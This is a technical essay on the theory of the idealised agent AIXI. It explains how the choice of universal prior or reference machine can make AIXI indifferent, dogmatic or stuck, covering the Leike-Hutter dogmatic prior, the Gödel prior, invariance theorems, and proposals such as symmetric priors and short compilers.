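Very low scores are as hard to achieve as very high ones. Leike and Hutter point out that replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns an agent that maximises reward into one that minimises it. The lowest score therefore belongs to a reward-minimising counterpart of AIXI, which has to understand its environment just as well in order to avoid reward. Incompetent agents usually score somewhere in between. If the prior gives each environment the same weight as its copy with the rewards inverted, any agent that ignores its rewards scores 1/2 (setting aside environments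 that can end early). Examples are an agent that acts at random and one that repeats a single action forever.

AIXI is incomputable, but Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies come arbitrarily close to any score that some policy attains. The proof uses a lookup table. Take any deterministic policy, store the actions it would take during the first $k$ steps, and repeat one arbitrary action forever after that. The new policy is computable because the table is finite. It collects the same expected rewards as the original for $k$ steps, so only the later rewards can differ. With geometric discounting, those carry a share $\gamma^k$ of the total weight, and therefore

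$$\left| \Upsilon_\xi(\pi) - \Upsilon_\xi(\tilde\pi) \right| \le \gamma^k .$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, storing AIXI's first 44 actions is enough to come within 0.01 of its score, since $0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 actions. The table needs an entry for every sequence of percepts that the agent might see, so even with only two possible percepts, 44 steps require about 17.6 trillion entries. The theorem shows that a suitable table exists, but filling it in would require knowing what AIXI does.

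Legg and Hutter had already discussed lookup tables in their reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up stored answers. They said they don't care how an agent works inside, provided it performs well in a wide range of environments. That is a reasonable answer to Block, because his machine keeps producing good replies for as long as the test lasts. The 44-step table, however, ignores all input from step 45 on. It could then receive no further reward in an environment where AIXI would keep earning 1 at every step, and its score would still be within 0.01 of AIXI's.

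The number 44 depends on the discount factor, which the 2007 version doesn't have, but a table still works for that version. AIXI's expected total reward, averaged over the environments, is finite, so the part that arrives after step $k$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. A long enough table therefore loses as little of the score as we like, although we no longer have a simple formula for its length. Legg and Hutter concluded from theorems about AIXI, including one about its long-run behaviour, that any machine with a very high score on their measure must be optimal in many strong senses. But a table that stops learning can come as close to AIXI's score as we like, so a very high score doesn't guarantee good long-run behaviour.

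## How a change of prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence only when the measure uses the same prior as the agent. A prior that puts nearly all its weight on one strange environment still counts as universal, as long as every other environment keeps some positive weight. Leike and Hutter used this freedom to build priors under which AIXI acts almost as badly as possible, even though it always takes the action with the highest value in its mixture.

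### Adding one environment to the mixture

Most of these constructions use a short lemma. Take a universal mixture $\xi$ whose weights a program can approximate from below, and any environment $\rho$ in the class. Choose rational numbers $q > 0$ and $q' \ge 0$ that add up to at most 1. Then

$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

is also a universal mixture. The new prior multiplies every old weight by $q$ and then adds $q'$ to the weight of $\rho$. Since $q$ is positive, no weight falls to zero, and the new total is at most $q + q'$. With rational numbers, a program can still approximate the new mixture from below. We can therefore give any environment an extra weight of 0.999, or any other rational number below 1, and still have a universal prior.

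Leike and Hutter apply the lemma to an environment like $\nu_L$, where going left first leads to heaven and going right first leads to hell. Suppose this environment has weight 0.999 and an ordinary universal mixture has the remaining 0.001. A policy that goes left first has a value above 0.999, and one that goes right first has a value below 0.001. A policy's performance in all other computable environments combined can change its value by at most 0.001.

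The same change does much less harm to a predictor. Cutting the true sequence's weight to a thousandth is equivalent to making its program about 10 bits longer. For a sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, the bound on the number of errors rises from about 28 to about 42. But an agent may never see the evidence that would correct its prior, because that evidence can depend on actions it doesn't take.

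### The indifference prior

The first bad prior makes every policy equally good for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, after which rewards no longer count. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define the mixture here by feeding random bits to the reference machine as its program, so a program of length $\ell$ has weight $2^{-\ell}$.

They then replace the reference machine with one that treats the first $m$ bits of each program as a list of switches. If the $k$-th switch is 1, the machine flips the agent's $k$-th action (0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0), and if the switch is 0, it leaves the action unchanged. This operation is called XOR. The machine then runs the rest of the program with the altered actions as input.

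For a lifetime of two steps there are four possible settings of the switches, and each has the same weight. The table gives the actions that the rest of the program receives:

| Agent's actions | Switches 00 | Switches 01 | Switches 10 | Switches 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

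Every row contains the same four pairs in a different order. Whatever the agent does, the program receives each pair with probability 1/4, so the probabilities of the percepts, and therefore the agent's expected reward, do not depend on its actions.

The agent's first reward doesn't help it choose its second action. Suppose the original program gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. If the agent takes action 1 and receives a reward of 1, it can infer that the first switch was 0. But it learns nothing about the second switch, so either action still has an even chance of being rewarded.

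The same argument works for every program and every finite lifetime. With more than two actions, we can replace flipping with addition modulo the number of actions. Under this prior all policies have the highest possible value, so every policy counts as AIXI, and the agent's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

The machine has to be built for a particular lifetime of $m$ steps. An agent that lives longer can influence its rewards again once the switches run out. The switches also make every program $m$ bits longer, which is one reason Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural. They point out that prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, Solomonoff's error bound doesn't rule out a mistake at every one of the first $m$ steps.

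### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior can make AIXI follow one chosen policy. Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, such as always doing nothing, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ with two rules:

- As long as the agent has always acted as $\pi$ would, $\nu$ returns percepts with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$.
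- From the first action that differs from $\pi$'s, it returns a reward of 0 forever.

The policy has to be computable so that a program for $\nu$ can check whether the agent is following it. For a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is a universal mixture by the mixing lemma. Leike and Hutter call its prior *dogmatic* because the threat of hell makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy $\pi$ as if it were an ideology.

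Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has the history $h$. Both parts of the mixture gave this history the same probability, $\xi(h)$, so Bayes' rule gives $\nu$ a share of

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\,\xi(h)}{\frac{1}{2}\,\xi(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

and leaves $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. The probability of the history cancels out, so these shares are the same after a million steps as after one. The agent can learn a great deal about the world in that time, but everything it sees is exactly as likely with the threat as without it. Only a deviation from $\pi$ could show that the threat is empty.

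If the agent follows $\pi$, its value is $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ under both parts of the mixture. If it deviates, its value is 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore takes $\pi$'s action whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a policy worth only 0.02, the comparison looks like this:

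| Choice | Value if the threat is real (weight 0.9901) | Value if it is not (weight 0.0099) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following $\pi$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Deviate, at best | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |

AIXI stays with a policy that earns a fiftieth of the maximum reward, even if leaving it would in fact lead straight to heaven.

Leike proves the theorem slightly differently in his thesis. He gives every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and sends the agent to hell if it deviates. He then moves most of each environment's weight to its twin. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that discovers it is in a world where people play chess still thinks the twin with hell in it is 99 times as likely as the original. This proof also works for classes of environments that don't contain the mixture, provided they contain the twins.

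*AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a browser demonstration of AIXI and related agents, includes a small simulation of the effect. The agent starts in the corner of a grid. Its prior gives a high probability, though less than 1, to the adjacent squares being traps in which it would lose 5 points at every step forever, while it loses only 1 point per step by waiting. The agent waited in the corner for the whole simulation and collected no positive rewards, although the grid had no traps. This confirms that the mechanism works in a running program, but it is weak evidence about ordinary priors, because the experimenters designed this prior to produce the effect.

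### Why the threat has to imitate the ordinary mixture

A simpler illustration of the result circulated online in 2015. It has two environments, Heaven and Hell, which both give a small reward, say 0.01, whenever the agent outputs 0. In Heaven, outputting 1 gives a reward of 1. In Hell, the agent never receives another reward after its first 1. If Hell is more than 100 times as likely as Heaven, the expected reward per step from outputting 1 is less than 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is below the 0.01 from outputting 0. The agent therefore outputs 0 forever and never finds out which environment it is in.

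One reader objected that this was a bad illustration because an AIXI actually built with such a prior would soon discover that it wasn't in Hell. The real world doesn't give a reward of exactly 0.01 for every 0, and the first different reward would rule out both environments and leave the agent with whatever else its prior contained. The reader suggested a different Hell, which returns the same percepts as a standard universal mixture as long as the agent keeps printing "I am stupid" and gives no reward after it prints anything else. This is the dogmatic prior with a constant policy as $\pi$. The illustration's author replied that it was meant to show an agent in Heaven behaving as if it were in Hell, and agreed that the replacement was more general.

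The objection seems correct to me. The simple example still explains why an agent might refuse to experiment, but the agent refuses only as long as the evidence is consistent with Hell. Under the dogmatic prior, the evidence is always consistent with Hell.

Other readers doubted that the agent in the simple example was doing anything wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that opening a door means eternal torment has a good reason to leave it shut. Likewise, AIXI with the dogmatic prior acts optimally given its beliefs. But the definition of a universal prior allows those beliefs, so the definition can't by itself ensure that AIXI acts sensibly.

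### Imitating a policy in every environment

The theorem about the dogmatic prior applies only while $\pi$'s expected reward is above $\varepsilon$. In some environments $\pi$ may receive no reward for a long time, and the agent might then give up on it. Leike and Hutter show that a small enough $\varepsilon$ can delay this until it hardly affects the value:

1. Choose a margin, say 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, only the first 44 steps matter at this margin, as with the lookup table.
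2. There are only finitely many histories of up to 44 steps. After each one, $\pi$ still has some positive expected value under $\xi$, because some environment in the class returns exactly those percepts and then starts paying. The smallest of these values is therefore positive.
3. Set $\varepsilon$ below that smallest value and construct the dogmatic prior for $\pi$. AIXI now takes $\pi$'s actions for the first 44 steps, whatever the environment returns.

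Rewards after that point can't change the value by 0.01 or more. So for every computable policy and every margin, there is a single universal prior that brings AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's in every environment, including incomputable ones. The required $\varepsilon$ may be extremely small, since the agent has to keep following the policy even after 44 rewards of 0 in a row.

With a finite lifetime, each deterministic policy $\pi$ has a prior under which AIXI takes $\pi$'s action at every step of its life and any other action would be strictly worse. The policy doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can store everything it does before the lifetime ends. Leike and Hutter give this result the heading "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI". It is stronger than the result for the indifference prior, which makes every policy an AIXI only by making them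 all tie.

### Predicting a third of the bits

These results imply that, with some priors, AIXI can do worse than random guessing at a simple task. Suppose the agent has to predict a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic prior for $\pi$ can make AIXI do the same, while an agent that guessed at random would get about half the bits right.

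For example, suppose the sequence is all zeros and $\pi$ repeats the guesses 0, 1, 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value of this policy is never below about 0.30, because the next correct guess is at most three steps away. AIXI can become almost certain that the next bit is 0 and still fail at this task by guessing 1 whenever $\pi$ does, because it expects hell if it guesses 0.

Leike and Hutter give two more cases:

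- **Loops.** In a Markov decision process, an environment where the next percept depends only on the current state and action, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that has a nonzero expected reward.
- **Slot machines.** Given several machines with unknown payouts, AIXI can keep playing any one of them that pays something on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it could stay at a machine that it expects to pay 0.02 per play and never try the one next to it that pays 0.9.

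The same trick works against Bayesian agents generally, as long as the class contains the threatening environments and we can choose the weights freely. Leike and Hutter mention a notable exception for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to any state, so no hell is permanent, and the discounting makes it look further and further ahead.

### When the threat fails

The threat can fail if $\pi$'s expected reward falls below $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\pi$ is worth 0.005, and the best alternative under $\xi$ is worth 0.9. Deviating is then worth about 0.0089, which is more than the 0.005 from obeying, even with a 99% chance of hell. If the best alternative were worth only 0.3, deviating would be worth about 0.003 and the agent would still obey, so a value above $\varepsilon$ is sufficient for obedience but not necessary.

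If the agent deviates from $\pi$ once and then receives a reward above 0, the threatening environment loses all its weight, because it gives such a reward zero probability. From then on, the agent acts like an AIXI with the ordinary mixture $\xi$. Someone supervising the agent could therefore try to free it from the dogma by withholding rewards until it expects almost no reward from following $\pi$. This could be hard if $\varepsilon$ is very small, because an occasional accidental reward might keep the agent following $\pi$.

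The reward that the agent expects has to stay above $\varepsilon$, and at first this expectation may have little to do with the reward it will really get. The two converge over time, because a Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of the policy it is following. In the example with the zeros, the expected value of $\pi$ approaches its true value of at least 0.30. It is also positive at every earlier step, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps the agent guessing 0, 1, 1 forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that added exploration, for instance through Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem.

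An agent that cares only about its next reward can also stop following $\pi$. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is always one step, since "no threat of hell can deter" such an agent. In the example with the zeros, after enough wrong guesses, the agent expects a reward close to 0 whenever $\pi$ tells it to guess 1. It gives no weight to later correct guesses or to an eternity in hell, so it has nothing to lose by guessing 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent keeps following $\pi$ because those later rewards count.

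### Scores near the minimum and near the maximum

A policy's universal intelligence is its value in a mixture of environments, so changing the mixture can change the score drastically. Leike and Hutter prove this in three ways.

On a fixed measure, a change of prior can bring AIXI's score within 0.01 of the minimum, a result Leike and Hutter summarise as "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Some computable policy scores within 0.005 of the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI's value differ from that policy's by less than 0.005 in every environment. When scored under its own prior, this AIXI still has the maximum score.

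Changing only the mixture used to score policies can make any deterministic AIXI score close to 0. Suppose an environment sends the agent to hell if it takes AIXI's first action and to heaven if it takes any other, and a new mixture gives this environment a weight of 0.99. Under that mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The proof uses only the mixing lemma and holds however sensible AIXI's own prior is.

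For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any margin, some universal prior puts the policy's intelligence score within that margin of the maximum. Leike and Hutter derive this from the dogmatic prior. AIXI has the maximum score under its own prior, and with the dogmatic prior the chosen policy has nearly the same value as AIXI.

A score close to the maximum under a dogmatic prior can still be low in absolute terms. In the version with twin environments, the chosen policy has the same score as before, and the threat lowers the scores of other policies. If doing nothing scored 0.3 before, it still scores 0.3, but now hardly any policy scores higher.

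A more direct construction brings the score itself close to 1. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent follows $\pi$, and 0 forever once it stops. If this environment has a weight of 0.99, then $\pi$ scores at least 0.99, and no other policy can beat it by more than 0.01. Raising the score this way is easier than controlling the agent's behaviour for long, because the score depends only on the initial weights, while an AIXI with this prior would rule the environment out as soon as it received a real reward below 1.

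In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Hibbard had already constructed, for any computable environment, a reference machine under which every agent's score on the measure is half its value in that environment plus an arbitrarily small amount. The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, which gives that environment a weight of 1/2. Programs for all other environments start with a long string of zeros, and eight zeros are enough to keep their combined weight below 0.01. If the chosen environment is a game of chess, the measure becomes little more than a chess rating, and Deep Blue would be near the top, although it scores very low on Legg and Hutter's own ranking.

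Hibbard concluded that the measure needs a constraint on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's own behaviour also depends on this choice. Balanced Pareto optimality is therefore degenerate in the third sense, unless something outside the definition determines the prior. We can make any computable policy come as close to satisfying it as we like by changing the prior. With an infinite lifetime, no computable policy satisfies it exactly, because none reaches the maximum under any universal prior.

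### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a bad prior for AIXI*tl*, a computable variant of AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXI*tl* considers only programs with running time at most $t$ and length at most $l$. Each program outputs actions and an estimate of the value it will obtain, and at each step AIXI*tl* follows the program with the highest estimate. To avoid choosing a program because its estimate is inflated, AIXI*tl* accepts only programs that it can prove never overestimate their value. It finds these programs by searching all proofs up to a fixed length.

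The Gödel prior stops every program from passing. Leike has AIXI*tl* look for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. He takes a program $q$ that lists all the consequences of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, $q$ runs forever, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

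Leike modifies the reference machine so that at step $k$ it first runs $q$ for $k$ steps. If $q$ has halted, the machine reports a value of 2, which must be an overstatement because no value exceeds 1. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Peano arithmetic can prove that if $q$ ever halts, every program overstates its value.
2. If it could also prove that some program never overstates its value, it could conclude that $q$ never halts.
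3. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent.

So AIXI*tl* never verifies any program, however large its limits on time, program length and proof length, and it has no policy to follow. The argument works for any formal system that can't prove its own consistency.

The weights don't change, although Leike calls this a prior. Since $q$ never halts, the modified machine gives the same output as the original for every program. AIXI itself would act as before, because its definition depends only on the mixture and involves no proofs. The failure occurs because the proof system can't prove that the modified machine is equivalent to the original.

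Leike regards the formal system as "another point of failure" and AIXI*tl* as needlessly complicated. He prefers to run an algorithm that approximates AIXI more and more closely until the available computation runs out. Such an algorithm doesn't need to verify programs, so the Gödel prior can't disable it, but a dogmatic prior can still mislead it.

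## Can a natural choice of reference machine restore objectivity?

One could object that nobody would choose the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter designed its reference machine to cause trouble, and they say that both of their bad machines should count as unnatural. Ordinary programming languages don't give most of the weight to worlds where the agent gets zero reward forever unless it does nothing. If we could say what makes a machine natural, and all natural machines made AIXI behave well, the prior would no longer be a free parameter that can produce any verdict.

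### The invariance theorem

In algorithmic information theory, the study of program lengths, researchers have long lived with an arbitrary choice of machine because the *invariance theorem* limits its effect. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ on machine $U$, and let $K_U(V)$ be the length of the shortest compiler, a piece of code that makes $U$ behave like $V$. Then

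$$K_U(x) \le K_U(V) + K_V(x).$$

This holds because putting the compiler in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ gives a program that prints $x$ on $U$, and the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ can't be longer than this combined program. Swapping the machines gives a bound in the other direction. If each machine can run the other's programs with a 500-bit compiler, the complexities they assign to a string never differ by more than 500 bits, which hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits.

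The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for a particular string. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we fix two machines and let a sequence grow, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero. But if we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything". Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), gives an example. If we toss a coin a million times and record the results as a string $s$, the shortest program for $s$ on an ordinary machine almost certainly takes about a million bits. But we can build a machine that prints $s$ when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine skips that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine can still run every ordinary program, with one extra bit, but $s$ now has a complexity of 1.

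The choice of reference machine can also change predictions. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. The term "gruesome" comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. On a gruesome machine, "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "zeros forever", so a predictor that uses the machine may see ten zeros and expect a one.

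### Why the error bound protects predictors

The predictor recovers from such mistakes. If it guesses the more probable symbol and is wrong, it gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2. Each error therefore at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the sequence so far. This probability never falls below the sequence's prior weight, $2^{-K}$, so there can be at most $K$ errors. A sequence with a complexity of 20 bits causes at most 20 errors, while the bound in Hutter's 2003 introduction allows 28. Changing the reference machine raises the limit by at most the length of a compiler.

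That length can exceed any given number of steps. Suppose a machine reads a program consisting of $k$ zeros and a one as "print $k$ zeros, then ones forever", for every $k$ from 0 to 999. If a program starts with 1,000 zeros, the machine runs the rest normally. At each of the first thousand steps of an all-zero sequence, the predictor puts more than half the remaining weight on the next symbol being a one, so it makes a thousand errors in a row before it behaves normally. The bound still holds, but it doesn't help someone who needs only a thousand predictions.

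### Why it doesn't protect agents

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a weather forecaster sees the weather whatever they predicted. An agent that always takes the same action can therefore learn its results perfectly and still know nothing about the alternatives.

AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows, but it isn't guaranteed to learn the value of actions it doesn't take, and the dogmatic prior relies on this. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, we can get a dogmatic prior from a machine that runs programs normally if they start with seven zeros and adds the threat of hell to all others. Normal programs then have 1/128 of the prior weight, or about 0.8%.

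A reference machine that makes every ordinary program 7 bits longer can add at most 7 to a predictor's error bound. The same 7 bits can make AIXI stay forever with a policy of value 0.02 when another has value 0.9. While AIXI follows that policy, its predictions match those of the ordinary prior, so it makes no extra errors from which it could learn. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

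### Requiring short compilers

Hutter suggested in his 2005 book that we should only accept a machine if it has a short compiler on some standard reference machine. This excludes Müller's machine, because a compiler for it has to contain the million coin tosses. We could also require a short compiler in the other direction. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds for their own bad machines:

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on the good machine | Extra bits to run the good machine on it |
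|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime $m$ | Descriptions of the good machine and $m$, plus a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior for policy $\pi$ | Descriptions of the good machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, every program on the indifference machine must start with 1,000 switches. A limit of 100 bits in both directions would therefore exclude this machine.

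The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can simulate the good machine using 7 extra bits. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the good one takes roughly enough bits to describe the policy and the good machine, and a policy like "always do nothing" has a very short description. A compiler between two real programming languages usually takes far more than 7 bits, so a limit that admits both languages would probably admit this machine too.

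A limit does restrict how strong the threat can be, because an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million requires 20 bits and each further halving of $\varepsilon$ requires another bit. But a 7-bit threat is enough to keep AIXI at a fiftieth of the maximum reward.

The criterion also leaves open which machine should be the standard, and Leike and Hutter object that it "just pushes the choice" to that machine. If the dogmatic machine were the standard, it would pass the test with a compiler of length zero, and the ordinary machine would need only 7 bits in one of the two directions.

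### Müller's random walk between machines

Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by comparing all the machines with one another. His bad machine needs only one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to run the bad machine's. He hoped unnatural machines would generally be hard to emulate in this way.

Fixing the first bit of a machine's input gives another machine, which reads only the remaining bits. Müller used this to define a random walk over universal machines. At each step, we toss a coin for the next input bit and move to the resulting machine. If only one of the two possible machines is universal, we move to that one. A *stationary distribution* would give each machine a fixed long-run share of the walk's visits. This share could measure how natural the machine is without favouring any starting point, and averaging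 over the machines would give one set of probabilities for strings.

He proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof uses a sequence of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ that works like a computer virus:

- $M_i$ reads $i$ bits.
- If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine.
- Otherwise, it turns into $M_{i+1}$.

The chances of continuing along the sequence are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Their infinite product is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least that chance of never returning. Every machine's long-run share of the visits is then zero.

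Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set switches to one fixed machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. Someone still has to choose the string and the fixed machine.

He also showed that no such set can be uniquely natural. We can relabel the outputs of every machine in the set using any computable one-to-one rule. The relabelled machines emulate each other exactly as the originals did, so their stationary distribution is equally good, but it assigns the probabilities to different strings. For example, a description of a gas might list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and emulation gives no reason to prefer either order. Müller concluded that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on a machine must fail. His argument is convincing for criteria based only on how machines emulate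 each other, but a criterion might also depend on what the outputs mean.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) takes a prior over machines as given and averages their predictions. If this prior includes all universal machines, the method produces the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. Averaging therefore only replaces the choice of a reference machine with a choice of weights for the machines.

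### Symmetric priors

Some of the outputs an agent receives are rewards, which suggests another criterion for choosing the machine. Legg and Veness built a practical intelligence test in which the first bit of each program determines whether to reverse its rewards. An agent that acts at random then scores 0 on their scale, which runs from negative to positive rewards, or 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

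In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose symmetry between reward and punishment as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question of what else we should want from a reference machine. They prove that, given a suitable encoding of histories, any machine can be made symmetric by adding one bit to the start of each program. On a symmetric machine, an agent that confuses reward with punishment scores exactly the negative of what it would score without the confusion.

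Symmetry excludes some rigged intelligence scores, such as a score of 0.99 for doing nothing. If a symmetric prior favours an environment that rewards doing nothing, it must give the same weight to the reversed environment, so the agent that does nothing scores 1/2.

The simplest dogmatic threat also fails at first, because its mirror image, in which the same deviation leads to heaven, offsets it. But the agent's own rewards can break this symmetry. For example, an environment can behave like a symmetric universal mixture for the first step, and afterwards for as long as the agent does nothing. Any later action other than doing nothing leads to hell if the first reward was above 1/2, and to heaven if it was below 1/2.

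Reversing all the rewards leaves this environment unchanged, so a symmetric prior can give it a weight of 0.99. An AIXI that gets a first reward of 0.8 will then do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Symmetry fixes the score of the policy "do nothing" at 1/2 but doesn't stop AIXI from following that policy.

Alexander and Hutter also describe machines for which renaming the actions doesn't change complexity, so "always go left" and "always go right" have the same score. This doesn't exclude dogma either, because a prior can put most of its weight on an environment that sends the agent to hell the first time it changes its action. Renaming left and right doesn't change this threat. AIXI would choose some first action and repeat it for as long as it expected enough reward.

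### Using knowledge of the real world

Legg and Veness say there is no canonical universal machine. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog favours environments with logical rules. For their test they used BF, a language with only eight symbols, partly because it makes random programs easy to generate.

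They also considered a complex machine that closely resembles the structure of the real world, so that the weight of each challenge would reflect how likely an agent is to meet it. This is probably the most promising way to stop the prior from being arbitrary, because facts about the world would determine whether the weights were good. But the designer would already have to know a great deal about the world, and AIXI is supposed to show how an agent can learn without such knowledge.

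Sterkenburg makes a similar point about prediction. Every universal predictor eventually learns any computable pattern, so the theory justifies them all equally. An argument for one particular machine needs another basis, and he thinks such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", the assumptions that help a learner with some kinds of data and hurt it with others. He recommends examining those assumptions directly.

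Legg and Veness expected very powerful agents such as AIXI to score highly on any reference machine if they could train on sample environments before the test. The dogmatic prior, introduced four years later, is a counterexample if the agent chooses its own actions during training, because the agent might never deviate from the policy that the prior favours. A trainer could refute the prior's threat of punishment by forcing the agent to deviate once and then rewarding it. But another universal prior can favour a threat that begins only after training ends, however long the training lasts.

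### Agreement and convergence

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Researchers could still program in their preferred languages, using interpreters that run on the shared machine. The proposal is meant to keep the hidden constants in the theory's results small, so that the exact choice of machine matters little. This is sensible for prediction, where a few extra bits mean a few extra errors. For AIXI, agreement would make results comparable, but we would still need a reason to think the agreed machine led to good behaviour.

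Defenders of Solomonoff's prior can also appeal to convergence. Neth explains that, for any two such priors, each assigns probability 1 to the two coming to agree as they are updated on more of the same data. But no program can compute these priors, so a real predictor has to use an approximation.

Every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. To construct one, we compute the predictor's probabilities at each step and choose a symbol to which it gives at most 1/2. Different computable approximations can rule out different sequences, and then they aren't guaranteed to converge. The same evidence may even drive them towards maximal disagreement. Neth concludes that a defender can't appeal to convergence to answer the charge of subjectivity and also appeal to approximations to answer the charge of incomputability.

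For AIXI, the appeal to convergence fails even without approximations. Two AIXIs with different priors may take different actions from the start and never see the same data. Even if they see the same data, they can disagree forever about an action neither has tried.

### AIXI as a relative theory

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only "a relative theory of intelligence", because its behaviour varies with the reference machine. Many Bayesians would find this unsurprising. Sterkenburg describes a standard view on which rationality requires coherent beliefs and a certain way of updating them, but doesn't determine the prior. Neth quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who wasn't distressed that honest people might never agree on some questions. Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence and we could choose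 a suitable machine to measure each.

AIXI's dependence on the reference machine is a defect if the theory is meant to define the most intelligent agent, because the definition is incomplete until someone specifies a machine. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without free parameters, so this one falls short of their own standard. The dependence is not a defect if the theory is only meant to describe how to act given certain beliefs, since AIXI still maximises expected reward under its prior.

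One response is to make only claims that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which uses Solomonoff-style probabilities in a theory of what an observer should expect, counts only such claims as predictions of the theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concedes that it has replaced an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary machine, but it proves its main result about the universal prior for every choice of machine.

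Applied to AIXI, this rule keeps Pareto optimality and the guarantee that AIXI learns the value of its own policy, but it removes nearly every claim about which actions AIXI takes. With a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is the behaviour of AIXI under some universal prior, so there is no particular action that AIXI takes under all universal priors.

Dependence on the reference machine is also a bigger problem for AIXI than for a statistician. A statistician with a poor prior can often correct it by running an experiment to get more data. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI won't run the experiment because it expects that doing so would lead to hell, a state in which it receives no reward forever.

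## Long-run optimality: self-optimizing and asymptotically optimal policies

An agent with a poor prior might still do well eventually if it gathers enough evidence. Some definitions of optimality therefore ignore early performance and require only that the agent eventually do about as well as one that knew the environment from the start. These definitions don't involve weights or a reference machine, so judging a policy with a strange prior can't change its standing.

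### Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies

Suppose an agent lives for $m$ steps and counts all its rewards equally. Its value $V^\pi_\nu$ is then its expected average reward, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best average that any policy can achieve in $\nu$. A policy is *self-optimizing* in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi}_{\nu} \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty, \text{ for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

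The agent knows its lifetime and can plan for it, so the policy may be different for each $m$.

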